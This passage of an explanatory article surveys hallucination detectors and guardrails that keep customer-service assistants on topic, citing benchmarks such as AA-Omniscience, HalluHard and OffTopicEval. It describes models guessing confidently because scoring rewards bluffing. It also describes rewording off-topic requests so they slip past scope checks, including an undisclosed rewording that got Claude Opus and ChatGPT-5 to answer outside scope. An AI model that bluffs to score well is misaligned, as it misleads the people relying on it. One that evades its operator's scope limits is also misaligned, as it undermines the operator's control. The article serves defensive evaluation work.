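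However, nobody established how the chatbot produced its reply. Rivers noted that Air Canada had given no information about what kind of system it was. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the promise to update the chatbot would fit a prepared script at least as well as a language model. If an employee had written the 90-day sentence into a script, a developer might not have thought to run a hallucination check on it. If the sentence was in the document the chatbot took its answers from, a check against that document would have passed it with a high score.

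For the check to work, someone at Air Canada would have had to choose the bereavement page as the correct source. Rivers observed that the airline never explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot. He reasoned that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a static page or a chatbot, so Air Canada would probably have owed the same amount if the chatbot's answer had been fully grounded in an outdated page.

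## Detecting false answers when there is no source

A grounding check can't judge advice on washing a wool jacket if the shop's documents cover only returns. Other detectors look for signs of error by comparing the answer with the model's other answers to the same question, examining the model's internal calculations, or searching the web. How well each works depends partly on why models give confident false answers.

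### Why models guess

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The team, most of whom work at OpenAI, argues that such answers result from the way developers train and score models.

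In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Any model can serve as a classifier: if it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, count the statement as valid, and otherwise count it as false. Test this classifier on an equal mix of valid and false statements. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least

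2 × (its error rate as a classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid replies to a question and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

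If somebody's birthday never appeared in the training text, the classifier can't infer it from patterns, so its error rate is close to one half and the bound on writing errors approaches 1. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text can be used to estimate how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Washing instructions for one shop's jacket probably can't be inferred from patterns either.

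Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

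Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with confidence *c* then earns

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and bluffing stops paying.

The pretraining half of the argument is a proof. The scoring half rests on a survey of benchmarks and the assumption that developers train for high scores, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations changing the scoring would remove. Some model behaviour does fit the scoring argument. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that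 traces of the obscure items appear in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the scoring argument to reward models, which score a model's answers during training and are themselves trained on people's preferences. People often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible false answer can score higher than "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the scoring argument alongside a stronger claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether "I don't know" counts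 as a hallucination. It would under Xu and colleagues' definition, which covers any mismatch with the correct answer.

### How often current models do it

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining. By the formula above, a guess raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is over 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in the company's general index, so wrong guesses now lower a model's score on a mainstream leaderboard.

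Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon is next, at 11%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

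Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 69%, because it gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions in every hundred that it didn't get right. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. A shop might well prefer Carbon, even though Fable answers more questions correctly.

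OpenAI reports 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI's technical document gives hardly any detail about the test and omits the number of questions. This makes it hard to know what the 4.2% is a percentage of.

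Long conversations about obscure subjects produce much higher hallucination rates. The benchmark by Fan and colleagues has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test had to cite sources. Outside coding, a claim counted as a hallucination if its cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. In coding, a whole reply counted as one if it used a package or function that didn't exist.

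| Source | Test | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Artificial Analysis | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% (calculated) |
| Forlini | OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | HalluHard, three turns, no web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% |
| Fan and colleagues | HalluHard, three turns, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.2% |
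| Fan and colleagues | HalluHard, three turns, no web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | HalluHard, three turns, with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | 38.2% |

The HalluHard models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, since GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5. The effect of later turns may persist in newer models. On the three subjects that required citations, the rate rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. In coding, the rate fell because the follow-up questions became narrower.

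### Asking the same question several times

Sampling methods draw several answers to one question and measure how much they disagree. The best-known measure is semantic entropy. Suppose a customer asks how to wash her wool jacket and the software draws ten answers. Seven recommend washing it at 30 degrees, two recommend 40, and one recommends dry cleaning only.

The software first groups the answers by meaning, so "Use a 30-degree cycle" and "Wash it at 30°C" go together. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. "Wash it at 30 degrees, inside out" entails "Wash it at 30 degrees", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a strict grouping would separate them. *HalluScan* (2026) then takes each group's share of the samples as its probability *p* and computes

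*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats, the groups of 7, 2 and 1 give

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning form a single group with *p* = 1, so their entropy is −ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings have the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the second set but not the first.

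Unanimous answers can still be wrong. If the model recommends 60 degrees all ten times, the entropy is 0 even if washing at that temperature would shrink the customer's jacket. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model answered questions from SQuAD, a public dataset, and all ten samples were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. Because 0 is the lowest possible score, a threshold low enough to catch these would flag every answer. Without doing that, the detector can catch at most about 88% of the hallucinations in that test. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, which only helps developers who can retrain the model.

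Long answers need a different grouping because ten multi-paragraph replies rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time. It draws 25 fresh replies, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open, and computes the entropy of those three groups. This method can miss errors in another way. If all 25 replies contradict the claim, they form a single group and the claim scores 0, just as it would if they all supported it. The detector should also check which group the replies are in.

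In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy with other detectors on Llama models. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct cases. For the larger of the two main models, with 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy caught 55% of wrong answers to trivia questions. It caught only 39% of invented entities (names, dates, citations and similar details) in long answers, and 26% in long answers to medical questions.

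Drawing ten extra answers also takes roughly ten times as much computation as writing one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes another 90 entailment checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to match earlier methods with 41% fewer samples on average. The main attraction of comparing sampled answers is that it requires only their text. As *ShED-HD* (2025) notes, the version that simply counts answers works even when the model's internals are hidden, so a shop could use it with a model from any platform.

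### Reading the model's internal state

As a model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates the chance that the token is part of a hallucination. The simplest probe that Obeso and colleagues built takes the activations *h* from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

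*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight learned in training, sums the results and adds a constant, *b*. The function σ then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error is often in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

To train the probes, the team collected about 25,000 responses. For the long responses, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not. Besides the simple linear probe, the team trained LoRA probes, which also slightly adjust the language model itself. The table gives the recall for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at a 10% false-positive rate.

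| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39.2% | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Long medical answers | 25.8% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| Trivia questions | 55.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| Mathematics problems | 39.8% | 68.8% | 64.8% |

The mathematics result is surprising because the probes were trained on invented entities, not on faulty reasoning. They seem to pick up a more general sign that an answer is wrong. But they aren't designed to catch errors that connect real things in the wrong way, such as the assistant saying that the jacket's wool comes from Norway when it comes from New Zealand.

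A linear probe adds almost no computation while the model is running, because it uses numbers the model already calculates. It can flag an invented date as soon as the model writes it, before the customer has read the sentence. Most of the work comes earlier, in labelling the training data. LoRA probes can also change the model's answers, so the team recommends a training penalty that keeps the adjusted model close to the original. This penalty made detection only slightly worse.

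Most shops can't use a probe on their assistant's own model, because a platform normally returns a commercial model's text without its activations. The platform would have to build the probe and offer it as a service. A shop could instead pass each finished answer through a second, open model and read the activations there, as *Grounding Probes* did for answers with a source, but it would have to pay to run the second model.

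Obeso and colleagues found that probes transfer quite well between models. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random invented entity above a random genuine one. A probe's AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on its own model's text. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognise some true statements. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that runs on GPT-6 Astra.

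### Looking the claims up

Search-based verification finds a source at run time and checks the answer against it. An older method, SAFE, splits an answer into claims, runs five web searches for each one and asks a model whether the results support the claim. SAFE reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so a true claim can fail because the supporting sentence is further down the page.

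The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard reads the pages themselves. A language model extracts the claims with their citations and writes a search query for each. Each search returns five candidate sources, and the judge typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF from them. If it finds the evidence insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times. It then selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text and assesses separately whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

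Those two rulings often differ. On questions about research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or non-existent source in 38.6% of claims without web search and 7.0% with it. Even with search, the cited source didn't support the claim in 29.5% of cases, and for GPT-5.2-thinking the figure was 51.6%. A check that only confirms that a link works would miss most of these errors, so an assistant with a search tool still needs a separate check of what it writes.

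Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies by hand, which took them around ten hours. The judge's rulings matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. SAFE's rates were 94.0% and 81.8%, and the students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time. Search fees for all ten replies were about $0.11, or less than a tenth of a cent per claim, and the rest of the cost was for the language model that did the judging. The total was about a third of what OpenAI's own web-search agent cost for the same work.

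Agreement doesn't measure how many false claims a check catches. Obeso and colleagues measured this for the search-based labelling behind their probes. They rewrote 100 Wikipedia passages, inserted 904 factual errors and had Claude look for them. Claude found 729, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Real hallucinations may be harder to find, since these errors were deliberate and the correct facts were on Wikipedia.

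Speed is a bigger obstacle than search fees. One sentence can contain many claims, and each may need several searches. Obeso and colleagues consider such pipelines too slow to monitor an answer while the model writes it. A shop could delay only the most important answers for checking, or check a sample of conversations afterwards. Web search also can't check private facts, and it may miss a popular myth because it can return pages that repeat the myth.

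### Declining to answer

Developers can also use a detector's score to decide whether the assistant answers. They set a minimum confidence, and below it the assistant says it doesn't know or passes the customer to a person. Raising the minimum lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and usually makes the remaining answers more accurate.

In an invented example, the shop's assistant receives 100 questions. Its confidence is 95% for 40 of them, 70% for another 30 and 40% for the last 30. These numbers are accurate, so 95% of its answers to the first group are correct.

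| Rule | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 71 | 29 | 71% |
| Answer if confidence is above 50% | 70 | 59 | 11 | 84% |
| Answer if confidence is above 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

The best rule depends on what mistakes cost. If a false answer costs $20 and withholding a right one costs $2, as before, then answering with confidence *c* costs an average of $20 × (1 − *c*) and declining costs an average of $2 × *c*. Answering is therefore cheaper only if *c* is above 20/22, or about 91%. Over the 100 questions, the three rules cost $580, $244 and $106. A shop whose customers mostly ask about colours and sizes, where a false answer does little harm, could set a much lower minimum confidence.

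Real confidence scores are less reliable. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after later training. Telling a model to answer only when it is sure is easy, but DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays despite that instruction.

Obeso and colleagues used a probe instead. Their system stopped the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as soon as any token's score passed a threshold and replaced the answer with an abstention. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The team considers that loss too large for practical use.

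## Keeping an assistant within its assigned subject

An answer can be true and well sourced but still outside the assistant's job. The teenager's essay on the First World War may contain no mistakes, so a check for false statements has nothing to flag. The essay also falls outside what the standard filters block, because a school essay fits no harm category and asking for one isn't an attack.

A free essay costs the shop very little, but other off-topic answers can do more harm. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) give the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. They also warn that an assistant may put its operator in breach of regulations by giving medical or legal advice it was never meant to give.

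### Lists of forbidden subjects

Bedrock lets developers list subjects to avoid, called denied topics. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, each topic has a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. The guardrail compares the user's message and the model's response with every topic and returns a prepared refusal if either matches. In AWS's example, a bank wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. The guardrail should catch "Should I invest in gold?" because it compares meanings rather than words.

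A deny list suits the bank because its assistant covers a wide range of subjects and only a few are forbidden. But the refund assistant has only one subject, and everything else is off-topic. A guardrail can hold at most 30 denied topics, so even if the shop denies history, mathematics, programming and 27 other subjects, the list may not cover a request for a wedding speech. Broader topics exclude more requests but begin to overlap with the assistant's job. A ban on chemistry, for example, might block a customer who wants to return a pan because its non-stick coating is flaking off.

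Denied topics can't express an allowed scope. Limiting an assistant to returns and refunds would take a topic that covers everything except those subjects, and AWS tells developers not to use negative definitions or exceptions. Its examples of what to avoid include "All contents except medical information".

Google Cloud describes a support bot using Model Armor whose custom rules against discussing competitors block the question "How does your product compare to Competitor X?" But the product's list of filters includes none for custom topics, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announce none up to 21 October 2026. The word lists that Google Cloud introduced in September 2026 exempt text from the filters to reduce false alarms. The overview mentions "topicality" in connection with Sensitive Data Protection, the service that looks for card numbers and similar data, so developers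 may have to write the competitor rule there. Such a rule could probably recognise a competitor's name but would have more trouble with a whole subject.

### Comparing a request with the allowed scope

The alternative is to describe what the assistant is for and reject whatever doesn't fit. The wedding speech then fails the check even though nobody at the shop anticipated it.

A developer can do this by measuring how close a message is to the assistant's own documents. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists, *u* and *v*, is their cosine similarity,

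cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism* (2025) uses this in an assistant for visitors to Hsinchu, Taiwan. A language model first sorts each message into tourism, questions about the assistant, or anything else. The software then compares the message with the most relevant passages in the knowledge base and requires a similarity of at least 0.70 with one of them.

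This check needs no separate description of the scope, because the documents define it. But similarity depends more on whether two texts share a subject than on whether they share a task. "Write me a funny poem about returning a jacket" is probably close to the returns policy, while "It fell apart the first time I wore it" may not resemble any sentence in that policy.

A language model can make finer distinctions. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Before the assistant searches its documents, a short call to a language model classifies the message as on-topic or off-topic. The check lets through greetings and questions about submissions, archive policies, data formats and methods in structural biology, and it declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. Greetings are easy to forget when writing a scope,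 and a strict check on the refund assistant might refuse to answer "Good morning".

The help desk's check only has to stop clearly off-topic messages. When a question is on topic but the documents don't answer it, the system prompt instructs the model to say so and direct the user elsewhere.

### A classifier trained before launch

Developers who want to train their own classifier before an assistant launches have no real user messages to train it on. Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency instead had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them on-topic and half off-topic. They defined a message as off-topic if it was irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. To vary the pairs, they asked for different domains and lengths and included awkward cases, such as very short messages and messages in several languages.

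The classifier takes the system prompt *S* and the user message *U* and returns the probability that *U* is off-topic for *S*. Because *S* is an input, the same classifier can serve a shop and a hospital without retraining. It should flag the essay request when *S* is the shop's prompt and pass it when *S* is a homework site's.

Chua and colleagues built two versions, a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. The bi-encoder processes the system prompt and the message separately with a small embedding model of 33 million parameters, then compares the results in extra layers. The cross-encoder joins the two texts into one sequence, so it can relate every word of the message to every word of the system prompt from the start. Each version takes about 0.03 seconds per message on an Nvidia T4, a modest graphics chip.

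The table shows their results on 17,201 invented pairs held out of training. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision, assuming half the pairs were off-topic.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | about 1% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | about 1% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 99% | about 5% |
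| GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | about 6% |
| Nearest match among six examples | 63% | about 4% |
| Cosine similarity of system prompt and message | 42% | about 1% |

Cosine similarity missed more than half of the off-topic messages. Without any training for the task, GPT-4o mini caught as many as the trained cross-encoder, but it refused about five times as many on-topic requests as the cross-encoder did.

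The 99% figures probably overstate how well the classifiers perform, because a language model wrote the test messages too. Chua and colleagues report similar results on pairs from Gemini, Claude and Llama models, but people may write differently from all of them. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), which presents a similar set of invented conversations, acknowledges that its machine-written off-topic messages are less natural and easier to detect than human-written ones.

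The classifiers also flagged many harmful requests, since a request for help with a crime is off-topic for nearly every specialised assistant. On HarmBench, a public collection of mostly harmful prompts, the bi-encoder caught 99% and the cross-encoder 83%, although the cross-encoder had done better on the invented messages. A classifier that flagged every prompt would score even higher on such a collection.

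*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) addresses the shortage of off-topic examples with a method that learns only from requests within the scope. It uses signals inside the language model to detect requests that look different, then rejects or reroutes them. A shop could collect suitable examples from its old customer emails but, as with probes, would need access to a model's activations.

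### Topical rules in NeMo Guardrails

Some checks use earlier messages in the conversation because the latest one can be ambiguous on its own. If a customer asks about returning a red jacket and then writes, "And the blue one?", a classifier that reads only the system prompt and the second message can't determine whether she means a jacket or something off-topic.

*NeMo Guardrails* (2023) introduced an early example, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes three kinds of rule in the toolkit. Topical rules keep a conversation on its subject, safety rules deal with misinformation and inappropriate content, and security rules stop the model from running malicious code or calling outside applications in risky ways. Developers write the rules in Colang, a language for describing how a dialogue should proceed. They might have the refund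 assistant look up the return window when a customer asks about it and decline when somebody asks for homework help.

The toolkit has to match each message to a flow. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the toolkit turns the message into a list of numbers and looks for a matching canonical form, a standard label for a type of request such as "ask about return window". It then adds the most similar flows to a prompt as examples, and a language model uses them to choose the assistant's next step. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the result depends heavily on this search for similar examples. If no stored example resembles a request for a wedding speech, the assistant may follow an unsuitable flow. In Chua and colleagues' test, the comparison with six examples had the same weakness and caught only 63% of off-topic messages.

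NVIDIA now also supplies a guard model for this task. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, the model receives the developer's rules and the whole conversation, ending with the newest user message, and returns either "on-topic" or "off-topic". Having the whole conversation lets it classify messages that depend on earlier turns, such as "the blue one". NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* explains that if the rules give the assistant a role, such as banking assistant, the guard model treats everything outside that role as off-topic by default. Developers can also add a deny list of subjects within the role, such as cryptocurrency.

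NVIDIA's *topic control* describes a guard model that developers add to check incoming messages. It doesn't check replies, so if a customer asks about returning a wool jacket and the assistant adds three paragraphs on the history of wool, the guard model won't flag the digression. Bedrock's denied topics apply to both user messages and replies.

NVIDIA trained the model on 1,080 invented conversations under 540 sets of rules, with about four off-topic messages inserted into each conversation. For a more realistic test, two dialogue experts wrote 100 off-topic messages for 20 banking conversations. NVIDIA's description of the model gives no scores. With only 100 messages, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

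### OffTopicEval

Many developers use no separate check and just write the scope into the system prompt. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for banking, travel booking and human resources. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, a standard refusal and some sample replies. They then ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and six closed commercial models.

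Each assistant received three kinds of question in English, and most models also received Chinese and Hindi versions:

- 50 questions within its scope. ChatGPT-5 wrote them, and three people checked them.
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions on subjects from anatomy to world religions.
- The same 3,351 questions after a language model had reworded them to look like part of the assistant's normal work. The underlying question stayed the same.

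The score combines the share of in-scope questions that an assistant accepts, *A*, with the share of off-topic questions that it refuses, *R*. *R* is the average of the refusal rates for plain and reworded questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two,

2*AR* / (*A* + *R*).

Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of in-scope questions in English and refused 69.73% of the plain off-topic ones and 4.21% of the reworded ones. So *R* = (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97, and the score is

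2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93.

An ordinary average of *A* and *R* would be 68.3. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the smaller number. An assistant that answers everything has *A* = 100 and *R* = 0, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 0.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
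|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% | 35.82% | 73.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
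| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

Lei and colleagues state that models miss an average of 12.24% of plain off-topic questions and 70.72% of reworded ones. But 12.24% is the average for only the three large models they name just before it (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B). Those models missed 82.96% of the reworded questions, and 70.72 is the difference between the two rates in percentage points. Across the 12 open models in the main English comparison, the average miss rates were about 30% for plain questions and 74% for reworded ones. Rewording is therefore as effective as Lei and colleagues claim, but the models missed plain questions more often than their summary figure suggests.

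The best closed models did much better, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refusing at least 95% of both kinds of off-topic question. Their successors may do better still. Lei and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't make an assistant safe. By changing the wording further, in a way they don't disclose, they got both Claude Opus and ChatGPT-5 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's scope.

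Claude 3.5 Haiku has the strangest results, answering 92% of the plain off-topic questions but refusing 78% of the reworded ones. Perhaps the model treated the elaborate wording as suspicious and the bare exam questions as harmless.

Lei and colleagues also conclude that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, makes models more likely to accept off-topic questions. Their results for seven sizes of Qwen-3 are mixed. Reasoning lowered the English score at five sizes, in one case from 79.28 to 42.12, but raised it from 65.10 to 88.64 for the 30-billion-parameter model and from 50.92 to 78.74 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Those two were separately released reasoning models, while the other five were ordinary models with reasoning switched on, so how a developer trains a model to reason may matter more than whether it reasons.

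### Restating the rules

A longer system prompt helps up to a point. Lei and colleagues split their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions with only the first part, 85% with six parts, and 71% with all eight. It never refused more than 5% of reworded questions. Mistral 24B's refusals of reworded questions rose from 7% to 77%, while its acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 91% to 72%.

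Adding a short reminder after the user's message worked well for some models. Lei and colleagues tried two versions. One tells the model to set the message aside, return to the system prompt and then decide whether to answer. The other tells it to reduce the message to its simplest form before deciding, which removes wording that disguises an off-topic request.

| Model | Addition | In-scope accepted | Reworded refused | Score before | Score after |
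|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | Return to system prompt | 98.29% | 85.43% | 53.92 | 94.99 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Simplify the question | 91.43% | 37.09% | 53.92 | 77.25 |
| Qwen-3 30B | Return to system prompt | 86.19% | 96.80% | 65.10 | 91.86 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Return to system prompt | 37.14% | 69.30% | 63.92 | 51.19 |
| GPT-5 | Return to system prompt | 98.19% | 73.36% | 89.04 | 91.89 |
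| GPT-5 | Simplify the question | 98.40% | 74.52% | 89.04 | 92.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Return to system prompt | 56.57% | 93.81% | 79.90 | 71.44 |

(The paper's text gives the two GPT-5 scores the other way round, so it isn't certain which addition did slightly better.)

A couple of added sentences raised Llama's score by 41 points, and it still accepted nearly as many in-scope questions. Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite began refusing a large share of in-scope questions, and their scores dropped. Developers need to test an addition like this on their own model before they use it. It's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reminder, because both additions also require the model to start its reply by stating yes or no on whether it will answer, and that alone may improve the decision.

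Training the assistant itself to recognise off-topic questions backfired when Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples, half of them off-topic questions with a fixed refusal. Qwen-3 4B's score fell from 50.92 to 8.89 because it began to answer nearly everything. Chua and colleagues also trained on invented examples and got good results, but their classifiers only had to detect off-topic questions. One failed experiment with two models doesn't rule out better training, but it suggests that a separate classifier is easier for a small team.

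### Long conversations without an attacker

An assistant may follow its instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. This is called instruction drift. For example, a customer might ask the refund assistant a dozen questions about returning pans and then ask for a pancake recipe. The assistant may be more likely to give her the recipe than it would have been at the start.

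To measure drift, a tester has to keep the off-topic question the same and change only the number of turns before it. Lei and colleagues did this with their banking assistant by varying the number of banking questions that came first. Llama and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused fewer off-topic questions after more banking questions. Gemma and Mistral started with higher refusal rates and switched between refusing and answering in 3% to 6% of cases. Qwen-3 refused about 99% of plain off-topic questions regardless of how many banking questions came first. When the off-topic questions were reworded, refusal rates fell more steeply for some models, most of all Gemma, while Qwen-3 again barely changed. Longer conversations therefore don't always cause drift, at least at the lengths tested.

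*Built with ArkSim*, a post by Ju promoting a tool for testing assistants, describes an education company's assistant, built on GPT-5.1 to answer only administrative questions. In the third turn of a simulated conversation, the user asked for help with a maths problem, and the assistant refused. In the fourth, the user wrote, "Just explain what a discriminant is," and got a full answer. Ju blames the growing length of the conversation, which supposedly weakened the system prompt. But the conversation was only one turn longer, and the wording of the request had changed. The assistant might have explained discriminants in the first turn too, and Ju doesn't say whether anyone tested this.

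Length could still matter in much longer conversations. If the system prompt has 400 words and the customer's first message has 30, the prompt makes up 93% of the model's input. After 30 turns of 150 words each, it makes up about 8%. How much this drop weakens the instructions depends on the model, as Qwen-3's steady refusals show.

Drift may also come from the pattern of the conversation. After ten helpful answers, another is the natural continuation. A second experiment by Lei and colleagues fits this explanation better than the one about length. They gave a human resources assistant one reworded off-topic question that it was likely to answer, then tested it on the other off-topic questions. After that exchange, Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of plain questions fell from 99.6% to 53%. Mistral still refused 99% of plain questions, but its refusals of reworded ones fell from 93% to 29%. One extra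 turn adds little length, so the earlier answer, or the persuasive question still in the conversation, must account for most of the change. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in hallucinations, with false references from the first turn reappearing in later ones.

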